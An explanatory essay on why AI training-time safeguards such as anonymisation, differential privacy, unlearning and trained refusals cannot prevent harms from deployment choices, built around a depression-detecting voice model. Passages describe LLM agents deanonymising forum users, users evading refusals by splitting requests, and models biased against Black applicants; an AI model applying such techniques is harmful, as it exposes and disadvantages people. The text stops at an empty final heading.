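# Safeguards fixed when AI is trained and harms caused by deployment decisions

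## What are training-time safeguards and deployment decisions?

A training-time safeguard is a protection applied while collecting data or training an AI model, such as a consent form or the removal of names from medical records. A deployment decision is a later choice, often made by another organisation, to use the finished model on particular people for a particular purpose, with particular consequences for them. Even if developers take every precaution during data collection and training, the model can still harm the people it is later used on, because those precautions protected other people.

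*Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) gives the example of a research group at a public university hospital that wants to predict psychiatric diagnoses from recorded speech. Patients volunteer their recordings and anonymised medical records because the work may improve treatment. The group follows the rules and trains a model that detects depression from a voice, taking care that the model itself contains no personal data. Later, an insurer obtains the model and runs it on people who apply for cover by phone, or an employer runs it on recorded job interviews. Some applicants pay more or get no offer because of an illness they never mentioned and may not have. On Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's reading of European data protection law, a model made up of anonymous data can be transferred without legal obstacle.

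The hospital is hypothetical, but the technology exists. Kintsugi, a Californian start-up, spent seven years developing software to detect signs of depression and anxiety from how a person speaks. It ran out of money while seeking clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (Hart, 2026, *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, The Verge). On 11 February 2026, the company announced that it was closing (AI Directory, 2026). It released its voice models to the public, hoping that scientists would use them to find and help people in distress.

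### From recording to decision

At the collection stage, the hospital's researchers decide whom to record and what to tell them. They know the patients and the purpose better than anyone later in the chain, while the patients know what was in the consent form. In one study of this kind, *Depression Detection at the Point of Care*, Chen, Bedmutha and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 1,108 recorded primary-care visits, 253 of them by patients classed as depressed on the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire. Using the first 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) that a patient spoke, their software ranked a depressed patient above a non-depressed one about two times in three, compared with one in two by chance. Chen and colleagues argue that clinics could use audio they already record as an easy complement to existing screening.

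Training turns the recordings into a model, a large set of numbers that converts a new recording into a score. Kintsugi began with Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model, and trained it further. The model card (the developer's published description) for Kintsugi's *Depression–Anxiety Model (DAM)* reports about 863 hours of training and test speech from roughly 35,000 people. It lists results from the PHQ-9 and a similar anxiety questionnaire as the answers the model had to predict. At this stage, a developer controls the data, the target and the tests. It can measure how often the model errs on people like those in the dataset, but it can't yet measure this for the people on whom a stranger may later use the model.

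After training, the hospital can keep the model on its own computers, license it on conditions, sell it or publish it. It cannot recall copies of a published model. Kintsugi published its model but withheld the audio "for privacy reasons", which protected the people who had been recorded but still let anyone with a computer score other people's voices. A hospital could also share the anonymised recordings and let the insurer train its own model. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier consider this equally permissible under current law, and they cite UK Biobank, a large British store of volunteers' health data, which shared anonymised datasets with insurance companies.

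Anyone who obtains a released model can adapt it. A third party has already converted Kintsugi's model into a smaller version that runs on portable devices. The page for that version, *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, gives the original licence as Apache 2.0, which permits commercial use and modification. For the intended use and limitations, it links to Kintsugi's card, which users of the copy may or may not open. An insurer's engineers could go further and make the depression score one input to a larger formula for risk. As Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier point out, the insurer might then never store or display the psychiatric prediction at all. Whoever adapts the model decides what the score will feed into, and does so with the model and its documentation but without having met the patients.

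Deployment begins when an insurer, employer, hospital or public authority (the deployer) runs the system in its own activities. The deployer knows who its applicants are and what it wants to learn about them, and it controls the recordings, which employers are acquiring in large numbers. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Henkel (2026) studied 70,000 applicants for real jobs who were randomly assigned to an interview with a human recruiter or an AI voice agent. Those interviewed by an agent were 12% more likely to receive an offer, so an AI interview does not necessarily hurt an applicant's chances. Fireflies, which sells voice agents for job screening and other tasks, says its agents have made 40,000 calls in 97 countries (Stan, 2026, *Fireflies launches Voice Agents for screening, sales and support calls*). A firm that records interviews in English already holds the input that Kintsugi's model needs,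 about thirty seconds of one person's speech, although using AI to interview people is very different from using it to diagnose them.

The chain ends with a decision about one applicant. An underwriter, a recruiter or an automatic rule uses the score to set a price, make an offer or refuse the applicant. The person who signs off on the decision may have seen only the score or a ranking partly based on it, and the applicant may not know that a score exists. This decision can come years after the recording sessions. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier add that, by then, mergers and acquisitions may have transferred the model to a company with no connection to the original research.

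### Data subjects and affected persons

The patients who gave their recordings are data subjects, meaning people whose data someone processes, here to train a model. The applicants are affected persons, meaning people about whom the deployed system produces a prediction or decision. In Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's formal description, a developer trains a model on individuals *X*₁ to *X*ₙ, and a user can then apply it to a target, *T*, who need not be one of them. The user can estimate private facts about *T* from a recording alone. The insurer therefore holds a medical estimate that the applicant never gave it, without having broken into any file or re-identified anyone.

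The same thing happens with shopping in an example from *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025). A supermarket studies customers who agreed to data collection and finds that 90% of the women who buy certain products will give birth within two months. Alice stayed out of the scheme to protect her privacy, but if she buys those products, the supermarket can still infer that she will probably give birth within two months. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) calls this the "tyranny of the minority" because the few who disclose something about themselves determine what others can infer about everyone who shares their more visible traits.

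A patient's consent therefore cannot cover an applicant, because consent rests on a person's authority over her own affairs. A patient may well accept some risk to herself for the sake of research, but she has no authority to accept, on a stranger's behalf, the risk that an insurer will turn him down. In an interview published as heise online's *AI models*, Ruschemeier called consent and the right to object the wrong instruments for this reason. She argued that people who use them believe they are deciding for themselves, when the effects fall on the whole community.

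One reply to this is that strangers also gain from other people's consent. For example, the volunteers' consent helps the next patient whose depression a doctor catches early. These benefits are real, as *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* acknowledges, but the same model produces the benefit in the clinic and the harm at the insurer, so a patient cannot authorise one without making the other possible. Another reply is that the insurer must deal with the applicant directly and can ask for the applicant's own consent. European data protection law applies again at that point, because the insurer is now inferring facts about an identifiable person. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier answer that applicants often have to agree or see their application fail. Whether their consent is meaningful therefore depends on the bargaining position of someone who needs insurance or a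 job, and nothing done at the hospital can improve that position.

A volunteer from the study may apply for an insurance policy some years later. Although anonymisation prevents the insurer from finding her record in the hospital's data, the insurer could still run the model on her phone call and infer much the same information.

### Protections that developers apply

Data collectors and developers have six main safeguards available before release.

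- Notice and consent means that the collector tells people what it will do with their data and takes data only from those who agree.
- A legal basis is the ground that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) demands for any processing of personal data, such as consent or a statute that lets a public health service use patient records.
- Anonymisation alters or strips records so that nobody can link them to a person, after which the GDPR no longer applies to them.
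- Data filtering removes personal, sensitive or dangerous material from a dataset before training.
- Privacy-preserving training limits what a model or its maker can learn about any one record, for instance by adding random noise during training (differential privacy) or by leaving the data on the devices that hold it (federated learning).
- Trained refusals are a chatbot's learned responses to requests that its developer wants it to decline.

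Consent and anonymisation are by far the oldest of these safeguards in policy, and *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* describes four decades of privacy protection built around them. Advice on the newest systems has kept this emphasis. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) urge policymakers to consider requiring developers of large general-purpose models to remove personal data from training sets and constrain the models' outputs. Yet some of the harms they list can occur without a leak of personal data, and can affect people who have no records in the training data. They cite research in which language models screening résumés preferred those with white-associated names, and in which models handling mortgage applications recommended more refusals for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones.

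Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, take this further by assuming that the privacy techniques work exactly as intended. Even then, they argue, people may be "un-seen" while developers build a system but still be subject to it once somebody applies it. This assumption makes their argument hard to answer with better privacy techniques, since even flawless anonymisation would leave the applicants in the same position.

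Trained refusals are built in during training but operate when somebody uses the model. They suit a chatbot, which receives a request in words and can decline it. Kintsugi's model receives an audio file and returns two scores, one for depression and one for anxiety. The file doesn't show whether a doctor or a recruiter submitted it, so the model can't refuse one and accept the other.

### Choices that deployers make

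The deployer chooses which population to run the model on, and that choice alone can change how often a positive result is correct. An earlier version of Kintsugi's model correctly identified about 71% of patients with depression and correctly ruled it out in about 74% of those without, according to Healio's *AI-based biomarker tool may serve as a promising aid for depression screening* (2025). If those rates held everywhere, about 45 of every 100 people flagged would have depression in a group like Chen and colleagues' sample, where 23% of visits involved a depressed patient. The share would be much lower among 1,000 job applicants with depression at the worldwide rate of 3.8%, a World Health Organization estimate quoted in *All I Hear is Noise* (2026). The model would flag 27 of the 38 applicants who have depression and 250 of the 962 who do not, so about nine in ten of those flagged would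 not have depression.

The rates may not hold, either. *All I Hear is Noise* observes that researchers on speech and depression have paid comparatively little attention to recording conditions and interviewer effects, which could distort a model's results. A model might have learned about the room or the microphone as well as the patient. Kintsugi warns in its card that performance may fall on speech that is noisy or recorded outside controlled settings. Calls to an insurer's hotline fit that description.

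The deployer next chooses the threshold, the score above which it treats somebody as depressed. Kintsugi supplies cut-offs that correspond to PHQ-9 totals of 10 and 15, along with tools for users to set their own, including a middle band in which the system gives no result. A lower threshold identifies more of the people who are depressed but also flags more who are not. A clinic may accept the extra false alarms because each one only leads to a conversation with a doctor. If an insurer sets the same threshold, healthy applicants bear the consequences of its false alarms.

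That difference comes from what the deployer does with a score. Kintsugi lists mental health research, clinical decision support and "continuous monitoring of depression and anxiety" as intended uses, and the last does not specify who does the monitoring. The same score can lead to an offer of treatment, a higher premium or a rejected application.

Deployers also decide whether a human reviews the result and whether the person concerned can appeal. In Henkel's experiment the voice agents only conducted interviews, and human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire. A depression score is harder to review well outside medicine, because a recruiter has little to compare it with, whereas a doctor can question the patient and weigh the score against a medical history. An applicant can contest a score only if someone tells him about it, and an insurer that has combined the score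 with other factors in a formula may have no separate score to show him.

Hart suggested that employers or insurers might use Kintsugi's released model outside healthcare, though he reported no case of it. Grace Chang, the company's founder, told him that the organisations with most to gain from misuse also "face the highest barriers to actually deploying it", and that underuse was the more realistic risk. She may be right about which risk is more likely, but the barriers she describes apply to deployers, and if they are weak in some country or industry, nothing in the published model would replace them.

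Two ideas help explain what goes wrong when the model is used outside the clinic. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the context the information came from. Purpose limitation, as described in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021), requires anyone who collects personal data to specify a purpose at the start and bars further processing incompatible with that purpose. The GDPR's version covers personal data, and Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose extending the rule to trained models.

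Either idea still has to be turned into a duty for someone. The hospital can refuse to release its model or attach conditions to its release, but it will not be involved when the insurer picks a threshold or an applicant complains. The insurer sets the threshold and handles the complaint, but it knows little about how the model was developed and may profit from using it. Which duties should the developer owe to people it will never meet, and which should fall on the deployer that makes decisions about them?

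## What can training-time safeguards guarantee?

A developer's share of the duty to protect people depends partly on what its safeguards can do. Anonymisation, differential privacy and data filtering mainly protect the people who supplied the data, such as the hospital's patients. Trained refusals can protect other people too, but they depend on information that a chatbot often lacks.

### Anonymisation

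Software anonymises written notes by finding names, addresses and record numbers, then deleting them or replacing them with false ones. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) describes a tool that replaces each identifier in a clinical note with a realistic substitute and leaves the rest unchanged. The remaining text can still identify a patient, because few people share the same combination of age, date and location. The developers acknowledge that the tool alone does not prevent re-identification from such details. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) also lists occupation, family relationships and long medical histories among the identifying details that remain, and notes that de-identification works less well for some demographic groups than for others.

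Until recently, anyone who wanted to exploit these clues needed either a structured database or a skilled investigator with hours to spend on each person. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do the work instead. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities they could confirm because the users had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts, the researchers removed names, handles and other direct identifiers, and an AI agent with web search tried to identify the person. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and made no guess about nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

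Lermen and colleagues point out that people who link to their own profiles probably hide less than most, so 67% likely overstates the risk to more careful people. Their second test was closer to the hospital's situation. The AI company Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, with parts redacted to protect the participants. The agent tried to identify 33 scientists who had discussed their past research. It proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine of them correct, though they had to check by hand and could not be certain.

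A more structured version of the approach also works on a large scale. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, it found 45.1% of the matching accounts, and 99% of its guesses were correct. An older technique, adapted from a well-known attack on anonymous Netflix ratings, found 0.1%. The language models used clues that a human investigator would also have recognised, but at a much lower cost.

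Recordings pose an extra problem because the voice itself identifies the speaker. Anonymisation software can resynthesise the speech in a different voice. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026) tested two such systems on 4,949 speakers in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*. They used three speaker-recognition programs as attackers and trained each one on speech disguised by the same system, which gave the attackers a strong advantage. The programs could rarely link a speaker to other recordings of the same person from one utterance, but with five they linked most speakers on every attempt. The utterances averaged about five seconds, so five of them contain less speech than the roughly thirty seconds Kintsugi's depression model needs.

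Dufour and colleagues also looked at whether the same people were always the easiest to identify. Across 18 combinations of attacker, anonymiser and amount of speech, only five speakers were in the most easily linked group every time, while 86.9% were in it at least once. This suggests that a hospital would struggle to predict which patients an anonymiser will fail to protect. The group is defined relative to the other speakers, so 86.9% is not the share of people an attacker could identify.

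Disguising a voice can also leave signs of illness detectable. *Speaker Anonymisation for Speech-based Suicide Risk Detection* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 1,223 Chinese adolescents, 53.4% of whom had been classed as at risk of suicide in a standard clinical interview. Software trained on the original speech classified 70.2% of the test group correctly. The best single method of disguising the voices raised the error rate of speaker recognition from 18.5% to 51%, about the rate expected from guessing, but lowered the accuracy of risk detection only to 68%. With two methods combined, the accuracy was 69.2%. The test group had only about 120 adolescents, so the real loss of accuracy could be larger.

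That is a good result for a clinic, which can analyse vulnerable teenagers' speech with less risk of exposing them. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) similarly reports that software could still largely detect speech disorders in recordings of more than 2,700 German speakers after anonymisation. But researchers choose these methods because they preserve the signs of illness. An insurer that knows who an applicant is could anonymise their phone call in the same way and still score it for those signs.

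Ordinary text allows similar inferences. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer personal attributes such as location and occupation from what people write online, even without direct identifiers. Ogbogu (2026), in *AI, Privacy, and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference*, describes how OpenAI's GPT-4 inferred from a complaint about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn" that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. The post contained no name or address for an anonymiser to remove. *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that text sanitisers can catch an explicit city name but do much worse with a landmark that implies one. *Position* (2025) found that only 5.8% of the published work it surveyed dealt with indirect inference of personal attributes.

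### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the result of an analysis. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) presents it as a promise to each person that taking part in a study will make little difference to what happens to her, whatever other information an attacker has.

To provide this guarantee during training, software usually calculates how each example would change the model and caps the size of that change. It then adds up the capped changes for a large batch of examples and adds random noise to the total. The cap keeps any one example from changing the model much, and the noise hides the small effect that remains.

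The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, that differ by one record:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Here M is the training procedure, which turns a dataset into a model, and P is the probability over the procedure's random choices. S is any set of possible models, such as all those that would score a particular volunteer as depressed. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability that the model is in S, so a smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ (delta) is a small extra allowance that makes the condition easier to meet. Dwork gives the stricter version, without δ.

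With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit is a factor of e, or about 2.72. Suppose a volunteer would have a 10% chance of being scored as depressed and then refused insurance if she stayed out of the study. Taking part could raise that chance to at most 27% or lower it to no less than 3.7%, because the limit applies in both directions. A rise from 10% to 27% would matter a great deal to her, so ε = 1 is less reassuring than it may sound. The hospital could choose a smaller ε, but this would usually make the model less accurate. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

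Dwork also uses the example of a smoker called Mary to explain which harms differential privacy does not prevent. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums go up. They would have gone up even if she had refused to take part, because the insurer is acting on a fact about smokers in general. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from Mary's own participation. Dwork does not treat this as a defect, since learning such facts is the purpose of medical research, and the same finding leads Mary to join a programme to stop smoking.

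Differential privacy does not protect an applicant who was never in the dataset, because it only limits the effect of adding or removing a person's record. The model can still detect depression in strangers, as the hospital built it to do. *What's Privacy Good for?* (Gajavalli, Koizumi and Hasan, 2025) makes the same point about recruitment, where an AI hiring agent could learn candidates' secrets even if its developer had trained it with differential privacy. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, likewise describes the technique as a measure of the risk to individuals whose information appears in a dataset. If the added noise makes the model less accurate, applicants also get more wrong scores.

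Even for the patients, the strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one record. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google language model trained with differential privacy from the start, with ε of at most 2 and δ of about one in nine billion. Leaving aside δ, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to 7.4. Google counts each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a record, so somebody whose details appear in many sequences has weaker protection. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard limit for k records rises from ε to k times ε. If a patient gave ten recordings and the hospital protected each separately at ε = 1, the limit for all ten would be a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees almost nothing. The hospital would do better to treat everything from one patient as a single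 record.

What differential privacy can guarantee also depends on the stage of training at which it is applied. A developer can save money by starting from an existing model and applying differential privacy only to its own further training. *VaultGemma* warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the existing model may already have memorised personal information that the later training will not erase. For example, noise added during Kintsugi's own training could have protected the people it recorded, but not those whose speech OpenAI had already used to train Whisper.

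### Filtering and unlearning

Developers can also try to control what a model knows. Before training, they can filter the dataset, as Google did for VaultGemma when it removed certain personal information and reduced the risk of unsafe text. Removing information after training is much harder. People in the European Union can ask a company to erase their personal data, and researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, though lawyers still dispute this. Retraining a large model from scratch for every request would be extremely expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, known as machine unlearning.

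Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argue that people use the term "machine unlearning" for two different aims. These are removing the influence of particular training data from a model and stopping the model from producing certain outputs. A developer can achieve either without the other. An output filter may hide a patient's details while leaving them in the model, and a model retrained without those details may still produce something close to them.

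The paper illustrates the second possibility with CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The dataset had no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it included people's own photographs, some from Disney World, and the model learned enough from them to draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. To prevent this by filtering, the developers would have had to decide whether to go as far as removing every photograph of a costume, for instance, or every cartoon mouse.

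Health information raises the same difficulty. Suppose a developer deletes one woman's records and retrains the model from scratch, which is the most thorough form of removal. The dataset still contains people similar to her, so if a user enters her address and demographic details, the model can combine them with what it learned from the others and reveal something about her health. Bogen and colleagues think deletion may still be an adequate answer if her complaint was that the developer had used her records without consent, even though the model can make predictions about her.

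Dangerous knowledge is also hard to remove by deleting documents. A developer can leave the molecular structure of the smallpox virus out of the training data, but somebody could still derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry course. Removing the whole course would make the model worse for every student and chemist who uses it. The problem is even clearer with a depression detector, which would be useless if it couldn't detect depression.

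Later work has mostly refined this argument. Eleni Triantafillou, one of the paper's many co-authors, now proposes with other colleagues separate words for the two jobs. "Untraining" would mean reversing the effect of particular examples, so that the model resembles one that never had them. "Unlearning" would mean removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples represent. They illustrate the difference with a model that has learned to recognise shapes. If the developer untrains two circles and a star, the model may still recognise circles, because the dataset had many others, but fail to recognise the star, because it had few stars.

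Untraining a depressed patient's recording, or removing its influence on the model, might barely change the model if the dataset includes hundreds of other depressed patients, because their recordings usually teach it the same patterns. If the hospital used differential privacy, removing a single record should require no change. Unlearning would remove the model's ability to detect depression, which would mean altering it substantially. An applicant who wants protection from the insurer's inference would need unlearning, but an erasure request is a request for untraining.

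The cheaper methods may also fail to remove information. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) examined models after unlearning and found that most approximate methods had only suppressed what they were supposed to delete. The information could still be recovered from the intermediate layers, even when the outputs gave no sign of it. This matters most for models that developers publish, because anyone with a copy can examine or alter those layers.

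Deleting data from a model can create new privacy risks. Someone with access to the model before and after a deletion can compare the two versions and may learn more about the deleted record than either would reveal alone. *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms* (2026) describes this problem and adds that removing some people's data can weaken the privacy of those who remain. Even a model identical to one retrained from scratch can have this weakness, because the attacker learns from the difference between the versions.

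### Trained refusals

Developers train a chatbot to refuse requests by giving it examples of ones it should decline, or by rewarding it for declining them, until it also declines similar requests. This works best when the request itself shows what is wrong, but often it does not.

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described this problem in *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is close and ask her to open an attachment, as many honest emails do. The harmful part is the attachment or linked web page, which the model writing the email may not have access to. A model guaranteed never to help with phishing would have to refuse to write emails, including ordinary marketing. A request for an essay raises the same difficulty, since the model lacks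 the information to determine whether the essay is the user's homework.

The user also decides how much to tell the model. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. Each request is harmless by itself, so the user does not have to trick the model into breaking any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, near where the harm would happen. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

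The argument fits the depression example well. A psychiatrist and an insurer could give a chatbot the same interview transcript and ask about signs of low mood. Refusing both would deprive the psychiatrist of a useful tool, while answering both would give the insurer its medical estimate. Asking for the user's profession would help only if the insurer told the truth. The insurer could also ask how often the speaker hesitates or mentions being tired, and draw its own conclusions. An assistant with access to a company's files may have more context than the chatbots of 2024, but the company still decides which files the assistant can open.

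Engineers in older fields already assess safety in this wider way. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that the traditional assessment of a self-driving car covers road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with "upstream" work on large AI models, which typically examines a model's behaviour apart from any specific application.

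Narayanan and Kapoor allow for exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user intends, so a model should always refuse to make them. The two also accept that a broad refusal is sometimes justified even though it blocks some legitimate requests. Many developers block all nude images because a model cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented, but few people would accept a model that refused to write any emails.

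In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) builds on this kind of case to reply that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that blanket statements against either do not help anyone choose. This seems right. A refusal does little harm when hardly anyone has a good reason to make the request, and it can protect people even when a deployer takes no precautions. Some users also reveal what they are doing. For example, an employer who asks a chatbot to pick out the applicants with depression has given it all the context it needs to refuse.

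Narayanan and Kapoor also say that training models to refuse is useful, so the two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The positions differ more in emphasis than on any particular case. If a doctor and an insurer would word a request identically, neither position supports relying on the model alone. Anyone who modifies a model after its release can also weaken its trained refusals.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also look at hundreds of requests from one account, which may reveal a pattern that no single request would show, and suspend the account. An insurer that scores thousands of callers might stand out in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such monitoring much easier than building the same judgement into the model, although in 2024 they found little public evidence of how well it worked. The developer cannot monitor requests this way if it lets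 customers run the model on their own computers.

### Less memorisation and less leakage

Training-time safeguards have had clearer success in keeping training data private. Language models can repeat passages from their training text, some of which contain personal details. To measure this in its Gemma models, Google gives a model 50 tokens from a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. A continuation counts as exact memorisation if every token matches and as approximate memorisation if up to about 10% of it differs.

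*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that Google found no personal information in the memorised outputs of any Gemma 3 model. Google could have missed some, because it tested a sample of documents and relied on software to recognise personal information. In a similar test with about a million samples, Google detected no exact or approximate memorisation in VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy. Every version of Gemma trained without differential privacy had shown some memorisation, although the rate had fallen as Google changed how it built and trained the models.

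The protection reduced VaultGemma's performance to about that of similarly sized models from five years earlier. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 11%, against 40% for an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size. A hospital might accept some loss of accuracy to protect its patients, but a loss that large could make a diagnostic tool useless. *VaultGemma* presents the gap as one that further research can narrow.

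Lower leakage is valuable to patients whose recordings were used to train a published model, because the hospital cannot recall copies of the model. Anonymised recordings may become easier to identify as search tools improve and more information about people appears online. But the limit that differential privacy sets on leakage stays the same, however long somebody studies the model and whatever else they know about the patients.

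## How do deployment decisions cause harm?

An employer can take the hospital's voice model, which a clinic can use to find people who need help, and use it unchanged to deny those people jobs.

### One model in two settings

Suppose the hospital's voice model is much more accurate than Kintsugi's. It flags 80% of people with depression (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). A clinic runs it on 1,000 patients, 30% of whom are depressed, and an employer runs it on 1,000 job applicants, 5% of whom are depressed. The figures are illustrative.

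| | Clinic patients | Job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| People with depression | 300 | 50 |
| Flagged correctly (80% of them) | 240 | 40 |
| People without depression | 700 | 950 |
| Flagged wrongly (10% of them) | 70 | 95 |
| Everyone flagged | 310 | 135 |
| Share of those flagged who have depression | 77% | 30% |

The model recognises depression equally well at the clinic and at the employer. Most of the people it flags at the clinic are depressed, but most of those it flags at the employer are not, because the employer has far fewer depressed people and many more healthy people whom the model can flag by mistake.

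A depressed person is eight times as likely to trigger a flag as someone who isn't depressed (80% against 10%), so a flag multiplies the odds of depression by eight. Training sets this multiplier, but the deployer sets the starting odds by choosing whom to test. In the clinic, the odds start at 3 to 7 and rise to 24 to 7, a 77% chance of depression. Among the applicants, they start at 1 to 19 and rise to 8 to 19, a 30% chance. To make the employer's flags as reliable as the clinic's, the developer would have to cut the rate of false alarms from 10% to about 1.2% while still flagging 80% of depressed people.

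The consequences differ even more than the error rates. In the clinic, a flag leads to a follow-up talk with a doctor, so the 70 healthy patients who are flagged lose a little time, and the 240 depressed ones may get treatment. If the employer rejects everyone the model flags, 95 applicants lose the chance of a job because they were wrongly flagged as depressed, and another 40 lose it because they are depressed. With a perfect model, the clinic would find all 300 of its depressed patients without troubling anyone else, but the employer would reject all 50 of its depressed applicants.

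A model's error rates would probably also be different for job applicants than for the people it was tested on. *ML-based detection of depressive profile through voice analysis in WhatsApp™ audio messages* reports accuracy of up to 91.67% for women and 80% for men in a test group of patients with major depressive disorder and healthy volunteers. Job applicants include people who are grieving, exhausted or mildly unwell, and they may be harder for a model to classify than either the patients or the healthy volunteers.

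The same organisation could also put a model to both kinds of use. In *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System*, Karlin, Henry and colleagues (2025) evaluated a speech model at an American organisation that both insures and treats people, aiming to improve the detection and measurement of depression. In such an organisation, only the law and company policy might prevent a score produced for a patient's care from being used in a decision about insurance.

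### Four routes to harm

The employer's use of the model goes wrong in several ways that call for different remedies. First, the employer applies the model to a different population, in which its flags are less often right. Second, the employer uses the score to judge how well somebody will do a job, which it does not measure, and plenty of people with high depression scores work well. Third, a flag that would have led to an offer of help may instead lead to a rejection. Finally, without review or appeal, there is nobody to catch a mistake and the affected person cannot contest it.

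Missing review also makes the other problems harder to notice. In a clinic, the follow-up talk checks the model's prediction, because the doctor soon learns whether the patient is depressed. An employer who rejects an applicant never finds out whether she was healthy, or whether she would have been good at the job despite an illness. After a year, the employer's records might contain no evidence of the model's mistakes.

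The calculation above illustrates a changed population. There are documented cases of the other three routes, although most real cases involve more than one.

### A prediction of cost used to rank need

Health systems in the United States use commercial software to identify patients with complex needs, then offer them extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, which gave each patient a risk score. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients.

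The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, but health systems used its scores to decide who needed help. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on their care than on that of white patients with the same needs, and the software gave them lower scores. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this cut the number of Black patients identified for extra care by more than half. Correcting the disparity would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

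A finance department could have used the same predictions to plan a budget. A low figure for a sick Black patient might have been accurate for that purpose, even if the spending behind it was unfair. It became an error when a health system treated it as a measure of illness. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that convenient measures that seem to work well can be an important source of bias in many settings. Their study explains how this kind of error arises, but it is seven years old and so is not evidence about the software hospitals use today.

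### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters and other troublemakers, according to Retail TouchPoints' *FTC Imposes 5-Year Ban on Rite Aid’s ‘Reckless’ Use* (2023). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, sued the company over this in December 2023. According to Insurance Journal's *Rite Aid Banned From AI Facial Recognition by FTC After Misuse* (2023), Rite Aid built a database of suspects from low-quality images, many from security cameras, and the software alerted employees when a customer entering a store seemed to match someone in the database. The company did not tell customers about the system.

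Zahn (2023) reported in *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* that the company's use of the technology led to thousands of false matches. According to the FTC's complaint, employees followed people around the shop, searched them, ordered them to leave and called the police. They also publicly accused customers of shoplifting, sometimes in front of friends or family. The FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023) adds that false matches were more likely in stores in "plurality-Black and Asian communities" than in plurality-white ones.

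Base rates probably explain some of these errors. Almost everyone who walks into a pharmacy comes to shop, so even a low error rate can produce more false matches than true ones. But a company that counted its false matches would soon have noticed the problem. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had no working procedure to track how often alerts were wrong or how employees responded to them, and that it failed to train staff adequately about false matches. Rite Aid later switched to a system that let employees report a "bad match" and told them to do so, but did not make sure they did.

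The company disputed some of the allegations and described the programme as a pilot in a limited number of stores, according to Retail Dive. The FTC alleged in its complaint that the programme involved hundreds of stores. The case was settled, so no court had to decide which account was correct.

The settlement bars Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years and requires a monitoring programme if it later uses such systems for certain purposes, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. Rite Aid must also delete the data it collected and any algorithms built from it. EPIC, an American privacy group, welcomed this in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, along with requirements for customer notice and independent assessments. The notice and assessment requirements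 deal directly with how a deployer uses a system, regardless of who trained it.

### Grok's public image editing

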